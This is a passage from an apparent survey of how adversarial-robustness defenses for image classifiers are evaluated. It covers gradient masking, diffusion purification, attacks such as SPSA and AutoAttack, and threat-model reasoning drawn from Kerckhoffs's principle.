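Later evaluations used checkpointing to obtain exact gradients. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes one step at a time on the backward pass. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact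 gradients and found DiffPure and GDMP weaker than their designers had reported. *ADBM* (2024) used 200 PGD steps with 20 samples each and, according to Liu and Wei, put DiffPure at 45.83%, close to the 2023 figure.

In *DiffBreak* (2024, revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu report errors in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some of it, rounding made the denoising times differ slightly between the forward and backward passes. Other code ignored the input image's guidance of the denoising when computing the gradient. That omission is most serious for MimicDiffusion, a defense that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers had reported 92.67% accuracy. With the missing gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% if a single wrong answer among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker.

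The table shows how the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 depend on the gradient and on the counting rule, all with ε = 8/255.

| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Identity (BPDA) | One purification | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer denoising steps | One purification | 46.84% |
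| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All of ten | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier and tested only 256 images, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. Still, most of the drop from 81% to the low forties comes from better gradients, and the drop from 39% to 17% comes entirely from the counting rule. Du and colleagues confirmed that the gradient matters when they ran BPDA with EOT in their own setup and accuracy stayed at 86.08%.

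Miscounting successful attacks can also make a defense look weaker than it is. The DiffAttack paper reported that its attack on diffusion purifiers reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and averaged over 50 new purifications of each final image, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn that an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may have found an unlucky random draw rather than a reliable adversarial example.

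However, averaging over many runs cannot make up for a bad gradient. The purifier in *Stochastic Security*, based on a different type of generative model, had 54.90% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, averaged over 150 runs. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother neurons so that they could compute exact gradients. This version had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

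### Is averaging enough?

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all random choices can mislead the attacker, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that are vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with their corrected gradients. Against DiffPure, it beat the standard attack by three images out of 256 under majority vote. It did clearly worse against GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy where the standard attack left 16.80%. DiffHammer's reported advantage may therefore have come from faulty gradients in the comparison.

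Liu and Wei have a more basic objection to EOT. They regard it as a kind of transfer attack because it is designed for the average of many purifiers, while the defense uses one purifier with its own random draws. When they gave the attacker the exact draws that the defense would use, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 23.7%, compared with 59.3% for PGD with EOT and 71.9% for PGD without it. The EOT perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those made for the actual draws.

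They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, which probably overstates the masking. An attacker who knows the random draws has to fool only one fixed purifier, but an attacker who knows only their distribution needs a single image that fools many. For some pictures, no such image may exist within the budget, and then the randomness provides real protection as long as the draws stay secret. How much of the difference comes from real protection is unknown, because the better attacks in the table show only that part of DiffPure's original accuracy did not.

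### What randomness buys

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps a defense. One principled use is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that no small change would alter the result. According to Kassis and colleagues, these proofs cover only small L2 perturbations and require thousands of samples per image.

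Randomness increases the computation an attack needs. With 200 steps and 20 samples per step, an attacker computes 4,000 gradients per image instead of 200, and each one must pass through every denoising step. Du and colleagues report that 100-step attacks on the slowest purifiers can take several days. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defense is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The defender needs more computation too, since a majority vote of ten means purifying every image ten times, and Nie and colleagues concede that even one purification is too slow for real-time use.

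Randomness also makes tests less reliable. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, the accuracies were 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 purifications per image, they ranged from 55% to 58%. A designer who ran the test once with a single purification could report a ten-point improvement that was due to chance.

Randomness is a better defense when the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has a limited number of queries. Such an attacker changes an image slightly and checks whether the output moved in the right direction, and random noise can hide the difference. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the outputs of M queries on the same image, but can then try only 1/M as many changes. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested this with M = 5 and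 M = 10 on a defense that adds noise inside the network. Averaging made the attacks stronger even with the same total number of queries, but the defense still helped somewhat.

An attack is also more likely to succeed if the attacker can try more than once. An image that fools a random defense 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten tries. A login system can block a user after a few failures, but, as Kassis and colleagues point out, a spammer or phisher can usually keep resubmitting.

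## How to tell whether gradients are masked

When an attack fails, the tester has to work out whether the model is robust or the gradient is useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists four warning signs of a useless gradient, none of which should appear if the white-box attack is working properly.

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken the same step and then improved on it, so it has probably become stuck.
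- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack too.
- An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images. Such an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so an adversarial example always exists.
- Random sampling finds errors within the budget that gradient attacks miss. The study suggests trying at least 100,000 points.

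Every gradient-masking defense that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner knew of in 2018 showed at least one of these signs, though they acknowledged that the list might not cover all cases.

For example, Buckman and colleagues' adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on transferred examples. The white-box attack therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 13% of the test images. BPDA later found adversarial examples for far more images.

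A model that shows none of these signs may still be fragile. Comparing two attacks reveals a problem only if one finds adversarial examples that the other misses, and both may miss them. Random sampling is an especially weak test, because random changes within a small budget rarely fool even an undefended network.

### Searching without the gradient

A stronger check is an attack that searches systematically but uses only the model's outputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimization method from 1992. It estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at once in random directions:

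g = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ ( f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ) / 2δ ] · vᵢ

Here f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the attacker wants to make f negative. Each vᵢ is a random list with +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and δ sets the size of the change. The attacker takes a small step against g, projects the image back into the budget and repeats.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and f rises by 3 per unit of the first and falls by 2 per unit of the second. With v = (+1, +1), the fraction in brackets is 3 − 2 = 1, so the estimate is (1, 1). With v = (+1, −1), it is 3 + 2 = 5, so the estimate is (5, −5). The average is (3, −2), the exact gradient. A single draw gives a poor estimate, and a real image has thousands of pixel values, so the attacker needs many draws, each of which takes two runs of the model.

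SPSA can work where the true gradient is zero because it compares the loss at points a finite distance apart. In the BPDA example, the defense rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.25. With δ = 0.05, SPSA tests a pixel at 0.60 using the values 0.65 and 0.55. These round to 0.75 and 0.5, so the loss can differ between them. With δ = 0.02, both test values round to 0.5, so this pixel doesn't contribute to any difference in loss.

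Uesato and colleagues defined a model's *obscurity* to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk the attack measures. In terms of accuracy, this is the share of images that have an adversarial example the attack fails to find. Nobody can compute it exactly, but a better attack gives a lower bound. The team tested five defenses, first with the kind of attack the designers had used and then with one the team thought more suitable.

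| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | New attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradient descent with new random choices at each step | 1% |
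| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

They used common test conditions, so the earlier figures differ from those the designers published. They also attacked a version of PixelDefend that cleans images by gradient descent.

The denoiser, a neural network that cleans each image before classification, won the 2017 competition in which random resizing and padding came second. Its designers' "white-box" test used only examples made for the undefended classifier, and these barely affected the defended system. But the denoiser is differentiable, so ordinary PGD could have attacked the whole system directly. Comparing black-box and white-box results would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had run a real white-box attack.

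Against an adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is some evidence that the network's gradients are useful, though Uesato and colleagues called it far from conclusive. They also conceded that SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks. It was so slow against PixelDefend that a longer search might have found more errors.

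SPSA fails too if the model's scores are flat for some distance around an image. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves toward the original. At each step, it tries a random move that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small move closer, and accepts the result only if the label is still wrong. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect this attack, and Brendel and colleagues report that the attack also broke defensive distillation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it found slightly closer adversarial examples than three gradient attacks did, but Carlini and Wagner's attack did better on MNIST.

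### A substitute trained on noisy images

Another check is to copy the model's behavior into a network that has ordinary gradients. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, assumed an attacker who can see the model's logits but not its parameters or training data, and who does not know that there is a defense. The attack has four steps:

1. Make many copies of each image to be attacked and add random noise of different strengths.
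2. Record the defended model's logits for every copy.
3. Train a substitute to reproduce these logits by minimizing the average squared difference.
4. Run Carlini and Wagner's attack on the substitute and try the results on the real model, increasing the confidence κ if they do not transfer.

The noise rarely changes the predicted label, but it slightly changes the logits, and the substitute learns from those changes which directions lower the correct class's score. Using several noise strengths helps because the attacker does not know how large a perturbation the model can withstand.

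Hashemi and colleagues used this method to make adversarial examples for thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 and for a defense on MNIST that randomly removes input features. They also evaded two detectors, including a version of Defense-GAN, but the attacker had to know that a detector was present and see its output. Two black-box attacks without access to the logits missed adversarial examples that this method found, so a tester who relied on them to check for masking could have wrongly concluded that there was none.

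### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to improve adversarial training on ImageNet by making a network respond similarly to an image xᵢ and its adversarial version x̃ᵢ. They added a penalty to the training loss J:

J + (λ/m) · Σᵢ D( Z(xᵢ), Z(x̃ᵢ) )

Here D measures the difference between the two sets of logits, m is the number of images and λ sets the penalty's strength. With a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy against targeted white-box attacks, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty. None of their attacks took more than ten steps. Accuracy against transferred examples was higher, at 46.7%, so the comparison with black-box attacks did not indicate that gradients were masked.

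Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. The loss around some images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so the attack took longer, but it succeeded almost as often as it did against an ordinary network. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore applies to the released network and does not strictly refute their claim of 27.9% accuracy.

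Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested two less compute-intensive methods from the same paper. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3.

| Training method | PGD, default settings | SPSA | PGD, larger steps | PGD, larger steps, 10,000 restarts |
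|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

SPSA beat PGD with default settings on all four networks, including the adversarially trained one. When a gradient-free attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack missed something, but the cause may be poor settings rather than masking. SPSA's estimates were also far from the true values for the two low-compute methods. The gradient was still useful on these networks, but only from a few starting points, which took up to two million gradient steps per image to find.

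Mosbach and colleagues were less critical of adversarial logit pairing itself. They found it about as robust as adversarial training on MNIST and about three percentage points more robust on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it improved robustness by 0.2 points over adversarial training but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points. One of the networks that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.8% to 3.6% accuracy under attack.

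### What AutoAttack catches

Many of these errors came from a poor choice of step size, number of steps or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to make these choices. Its four attacks work as follows:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with a step size of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
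- APGD with a loss on ratios of logits aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of the same nine classes.
- The Square Attack is a random search with 5,000 queries.

The ratio loss in its untargeted form is

DLR = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where y is the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 12, 10 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/10 = −0.2. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/1000, which is the same. The kind of scaling that protected distilled networks from standard attacks therefore has no effect on this loss.

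Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They did not adapt the attack to the individual defenses, so many of the original tests must have been weak even for generic attacks.

Each of the four attacks can fail badly alone. On one network, APGD left 89% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the ratio loss. Another defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest signals in each layer. Against it, FAB found no errors, the two APGD attacks left 40% and 32% accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack left 20%. All four together left 18.5%. A gradient-free attack that beats three gradient attacks is a clear warning sign of masking, and even the 18.5% was probably too high.

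For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step and leave out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make them fail. This version of AutoAttack found lower accuracy than reported in all nine cases they tried. But AutoAttack can still do worse than PGD, as it did against DiffPure, and the tester must work around any step that has no derivative. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses.

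### Finding out why an attack failed

A tester cannot tell from a low success rate what to fix. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed six automatic checks on the attack itself.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more on average very close to the image | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
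| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in but not the real defense | A loss or stand-in that covers the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on distortion | A different loss |

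Silent success is a programming error, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

They repeated the original evaluations of seven defenses that were already known to be weaker than claimed, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired in every evaluation. After the suggested fixes, accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to between 0% and 9%. The accuracy of one defense, an ensemble of networks, fell from 48% to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10. No indicator fired for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one, whose accuracy stayed at 48%.

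Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, but not its other attacks, on the seven defenses. APGD cannot differentiate JPEG compression, so for that defense they had to transfer examples from the undefended network. These examples left robust accuracy at 51% and 70%, while the repaired attack left it at 1%. On k-winners-take-all, the APGD attacks left 35% and 28%, while an attack that averaged over random changes left 9%. Two indicators still fired for the averaging attack, so the true figure may be lower.

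A positive result from the indicators can also be hard to interpret. In a further test of six published defenses, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not show that a better attack would lower any of the accuracies. An unlimited search can get stuck far from the original image even if the search within the budget works well. Pintor and colleagues also compare an evaluation that triggers no indicators to software that passes its tests but may still contain bugs.

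The standard tools now automate some of these checks. AutoAttack prints a warning when it encounters randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if the Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks.

### The checklist in 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 signs, and not only to test defenses. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a network that finds and labels objects in images. It is a spiking neural network, which means its neurons communicate in on-off pulses. PGD with 10 steps lowered the network's accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042. APGD with 100 steps should have been stronger, but it lowered the score only to 0.056.

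Kang and Baek argue that this is not masking, partly because examples transferred from other detectors had almost no effect. That is weak evidence, since such examples may not transfer to a spiking network. A better argument is that more steps did help on the measure the attack optimized, which was the total confidence of all detections. APGD removed 89% of the detections, compared with 29% for PGD. PGD left many detections in place but made nearly all of them wrong. Comparing attacks by the number of steps is informative only if the tester measures success by what the attack optimizes. Kang and Baek acknowledge that they have not yet run the full AutoAttack.

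Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used the checklist to support a defense that adds a small module to adversarially trained networks to scale down some of their internal signals. They checked whether accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and as the budget grows, and whether the Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack's three gradient attacks. The module passed all three checks, and they concluded that it does not rely on obfuscated gradients. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 are less clear.

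| Attack | Without the module | With the module | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

Taking five times as many PGD steps hardly changed the module's gain, which Gonçalves and colleagues took as evidence against masking. But switching to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss, cut the gain by more than half, and AutoAttack cut it by about two-thirds. PGD seems to miss more errors with the module than without it, and taking more steps does not find them.

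The checks make it unlikely that the module's gradients are useless, but they do not show that the module adds nine points of robustness. The three-point gain under AutoAttack has better support, though an attack designed for the module might reduce it further. The module's scaling formula also includes random draws. If these stay active when the network classifies an image, the attacker should average over them, and none of the three checks tests whether the attack does so.

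## Why tests assume that the attacker knows the defense

Most checks for masked gradients assume that the tester can read the model, run the defense at will and adapt the attack to it. Few real attackers can do all of this. The practice of testing against such a capable attacker comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, and it suits classifiers less well than ciphers.

### From ciphers to classifiers

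In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Many people handle a cipher's machines and manuals, and an army cannot replace them all quickly, but it can replace a compromised key in minutes. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to be secret, and the key is the easiest part to change.

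Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reduced this in 1949 to the assumption that the enemy knows the system. He considered this assumption safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because someone will eventually find out how the system works. A tester can accept the first reason for a classifier while doubting the second.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they called standard security practice. They explained that an attacker who can submit inputs and see the answers, but doesn't know what kind of boundary separates the classes, may need a number of queries proportional to the size of the input space. If the attacker knows the algorithm, a few may be enough. For example, suppose a filter blocks some of the 1,024 possible values of a single feature. If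 any combination of values could be blocked, the attacker has to try all 1,024 to learn which ones are. An attacker who knows that the filter blocks everything above a threshold can find the threshold with about ten queries, by halving the range each time.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs's principle as a warning against unrealistic expectations of secrecy. An attacker who knows the algorithm, features and data completely can reconstruct the classifier, but they also warned that assuming such an attacker may be too pessimistic. They therefore compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In their study of a detector for unusual network traffic, one attacker knew all future traffic on every link. They called this impossible and included it only to find the limits of the attack.

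In their 2014 work on security evaluation, Biggio and colleagues contrasted security by obscurity, which relies on keeping some details of a system secret, with security by design, which does not. They asked designers to make minimal and realistic assumptions about what can remain fully secret. Designers can state those assumptions one at a time using their list of five things an attacker might know.

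### What a threat model has to concede

Terms such as "white-box" and "gray-box" had several meanings by 2018, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* instead lists the parts of a system that an owner might reveal or keep secret. It also gives the minimum that any convincing threat model should grant the attacker. The last column of the table addresses whether each part could work like a cryptographic key.

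| Part of the system | In the minimum the attacker gets? | Could it work as a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Yes | No, it is part of the system |
| Training algorithm | Yes | No, it is part of the system |
| Query access, if the weights are secret | Yes, but the owner may return only the top label | Not applicable |
| Model weights | No | Replaceable by retraining, but attacks transfer |
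| Training data | No | Hard to replace, and similar data are often available |
| Values of random choices made for each input | No | New every time, but the attacker can average over them |
| Distribution of those choices | No | No, it is part of the design |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner assumed a much stronger attacker in their own tests because the defenses claimed white-box security. A designer who claims less may assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but must still assume that the attacker knows how the model was trained.

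The study rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack iterations. Nobody can stop an attacker from computing longer on a private machine. The owner of an online service can, however, enforce a limit on queries by counting them and refusing to answer more.

### Testing the case for full knowledge

Details of a defense often leak, and attackers can often reconstruct those that don't. Huang and colleagues attacked an open-source spam filter and a traffic detector whose designers had published its algorithm. PDFrate's designers had described most of its features. These cases are good evidence that attackers will learn a defense's algorithm and many of its features, but weaker evidence that they will learn its trained weights, which a company can keep on its own servers. Barreno and colleagues allowed that even hiding the features may be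 realistic for a system with few installations.

How easily an attacker can get a model's weights depends partly on where the model runs. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) studied Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, and thought it unlikely in practice that an attacker would learn its trained weights. But Drebin can run directly on a phone. If its maker distributes it that way, every attacker with a phone has a copy of the weights, protected only by the difficulty of extracting them.

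It is also hard to tell how much secrecy protects a defense. Barreno and colleagues found it unclear how much hiding the training data helps, because an attacker who knows anything about the task can guess some of what the data contain. Later experiments measured the effect of particular secrets. Attackers on PDFrate who knew the features gained little from also knowing the training data and the algorithm. Hiding the trained network more than doubled the distortion attackers needed to evade Grosse's extra-class detector, and hiding the random draws more than doubled a diffusion purifier's accuracy under attack.

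These results show how much less effective one attack was when the tester withheld some knowledge of the defense. A better transfer attack or better averaging would reduce the difference, and no experiment on the classifier can show how likely the secret is to leak. Experiments can therefore measure part of the value of secrecy, but they can't guarantee that it will protect the classifier.

Full knowledge is also supposed to bound the damage. Let D(K) be the damage done by the best possible attack with knowledge K. More knowledge never hurts an attacker, who can ignore it, so

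D(K) ≤ D(K′) whenever K′ includes everything in K

On this basis, Biggio and Roli describe tests with perfect knowledge as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage. But the inequality applies to the best attack. A test measures the damage d of only one attack, and d may be much less than D(K′). If the informed attack is poor, d can even be smaller than the damage a less informed attacker would do. This happened with thermometer encoding, where transferred examples did more damage than the designers' white-box attack.

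The bound is much more reliable for a linear classifier like Drebin, because an attacker with perfect knowledge can see exactly which changes lower the score most. Demontis and colleagues used this fact to make Drebin more robust by limiting the size of each feature's weight. Drebin adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app and reports malware if the score is zero or higher. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 4. If one of its features has a weight of 5, removing that feature is enough to evade detection. If no weight can exceed 0.5 in size, the attacker has to change at least nine features, however much they know. This calculation isn't possible for a deep network, so its robustness against an informed attacker remains an estimate that a better attack may lower.

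Finally, an attacker who lacks the real model can train an imitation. Papernot and colleagues imitated commercial services with a modest number of queries, and Carlini and Wagner imitated detectors with no queries at all, by repeating the designers' training procedure on different data. Because adversarial examples can transfer from the imitation to the real model, knowing the design is in some cases nearly as useful as having the weights. Transferred examples can require more distortion, as they did against Grosse's detector, and examples tuned to one kind of detector often fail against another. Of the four arguments, this one best explains why tests assume that the attacker knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm, which are needed to make a good imitation.

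### Who moves first

Another reason to assume an informed attacker is that the attacker acts after the defender, since a classifier in use stays the same while attackers study it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack on a trained classifier as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then chooses a way of producing inputs, which may depend on the resulting classifier. A test with an oblivious attack reverses this order, because the attack is fixed before the defense is chosen.

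The result can depend on whether the attacker or the defender chooses first. Suppose there are two defenses and two attacks, and each defense stops only one attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense 1** | Fails | Succeeds |
| **Defense 2** | Succeeds | Fails |

If the attacker commits to an attack first, the defender always wins by picking the defense that stops it. With the same defenses to choose from, the defender always loses if it has to commit first. A 100% success rate against an attack chosen in advance is therefore no evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who chooses second.

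Barreno and colleagues point out that Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter depends on the defender choosing the filter after the spammer has chosen how to alter the spam. They add that it can also do worse than the old filter against a spammer who changes nothing, because it is designed for altered messages.

Defenders can update a defense after deploying it. The owner of a spam filter can retrain it every night, so an attacker's knowledge of last week's filter may be out of date. Maintaining the attack then costs more, which may be enough to drive away an attacker who earns little per message. But the attacker can respond to each new filter too, by repeating the old procedure on it, unless the retraining removed the weakness.

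### What could serve as a key

A defender who has to move first can still hide something by choosing at random. In the table above, a defender who tosses a coin for every input and keeps the result secret stops either attack half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin. The toss is the closest thing to a key in this game. Barreno and colleagues describe an early use of the idea in Anagram, which detects malicious network traffic by examining several randomly chosen parts of each packet. An attacker who doesn't know which parts will be examined must make every part look normal.

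The coin doesn't help if a single attack C defeats both defenses, because the attacker can use C however the coin lands. A good cipher has no equivalent of C, because working out how to read messages under one key doesn't help the attacker read messages under another. With classifiers, such an attack often exists, because adversarial examples for one network tend to fool another trained separately for the same task.

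Each candidate in the earlier table has this difficulty. Retraining gives new weights, but many old adversarial examples still work. Changing the training data has much the same effect if the new data describe the same task. A fresh random seed for every input comes closest to a key, but an attacker can search for an image that works for most seeds, as happened with random resizing. Huang and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem in 2011. They thought a secret random component could be valuable if it made a truly random contribution, but noted that many random starting states may lead to the same classifier. They knew of no strong guarantees.

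In 2018, Olga Taran and colleagues proposed a defense that explicitly follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data and may observe the classifier's outputs, but does not know a secret key that determines how the system transforms each image. They did not claim security against an attacker who has the key.

A simple transformation of this kind scrambles the pixels in a secret order. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the number of possible orders corresponds to a key of about 6,400 bits, compared with 128 or 256 for a modern cipher. For some networks, though, the scrambling adds nothing. If the first layer connects every neuron to every pixel, it computes

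W(Px) = (WP)x

where W is the table of weights and P is the scrambling. WP has the same weights as W with its columns in a different order. Training starts from random weights, so no order is special, and a network trained on scrambled images behaves like another network trained from a new random start on ordinary ones. An attacker who trains an imitation on unscrambled images is in the same position as against any network with secret weights.

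The argument does not apply to convolutional networks, which rely on neighboring pixels staying together, and it does not cover every transformation. It shows only that a large number of possible keys does not by itself make a system secure. Security depends on how often an attack made without the key works against a system that uses it, and a designer has to measure that with the strongest transfer attack available.

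### MagNet's random choice among defenses

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, relied on a secret choice of this kind. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild those well and adversarial ones badly. MagNet rejects images that it rebuilds badly and passes the rebuilt versions of the others to the classifier. Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker knew the method but not the trained parameters, and they did not claim to stop an attacker who knew everything. To make guessing harder, they trained a pool of autoencoders and picked from it at random.

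Later that year, Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet with an attack that stayed within this threat model and corresponds to attack C in the game. They trained their own autoencoders, made images that fooled them, and found that the images also fooled MagNet, with only a slight increase in distortion. Random selection gave little protection because the autoencoders had similar weaknesses.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites this result to make the more general point that when a preprocessing step is smooth and differentiable, an attacker can often defeat the defense by computing gradients through the step and the classifier together. MagNet's autoencoders are ordinary networks, so an attacker who had copies of them could do this.

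The break does not discredit limited claims. Meng and Chen made theirs testable by specifying the attacker. But that attacker still had to know the design, and their evaluation did not include an attack as strong as this knowledge allowed.

### Hiding the gradient from queries

A defense from 2026 makes a still narrower claim. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, call the usual white-box assumptions frequently unrealistic for models that users can reach only through an online service. Their attacker sees the probabilities that the service returns and can make 1,000 queries per image. Such an attacker usually tries to reduce the lead of the most probable class over the runner-up:

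f(x) = (highest probability) − (second-highest probability)

The defense returns altered probabilities, which give a different lead f̃. It chooses them by solving approximately

minimize ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

subject to a total change in the probabilities of at most 0.5

The product is negative when the two gradients point in opposing directions, so an attacker who follows the altered scores should go the wrong way. The predicted label never changes, and the defense uses no randomness that an attacker could average out.

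On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack with an L2 budget succeeded on 87.76% of images without the defense and 4.15% with it. With an L∞ budget, its success rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71%. The successful L∞ attacks took an average of 11 queries of the 1,000 allowed. The attack therefore seems to rarely succeed after the first few queries, which suggests that it gets stuck.

Javeri and colleagues attribute the results to the angle between the true and the apparent gradient. Over 100 steps of the Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, this angle averaged about 25 to 28 degrees. At 27 degrees, a small random step has about a 15% chance of looking helpful when it is harmful, or the reverse. But a small step along the apparent gradient makes about 89% as much progress as an equal step along the true one, so the average angle alone can hardly explain the large drop in success. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge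 that their measurements do not establish the cause.

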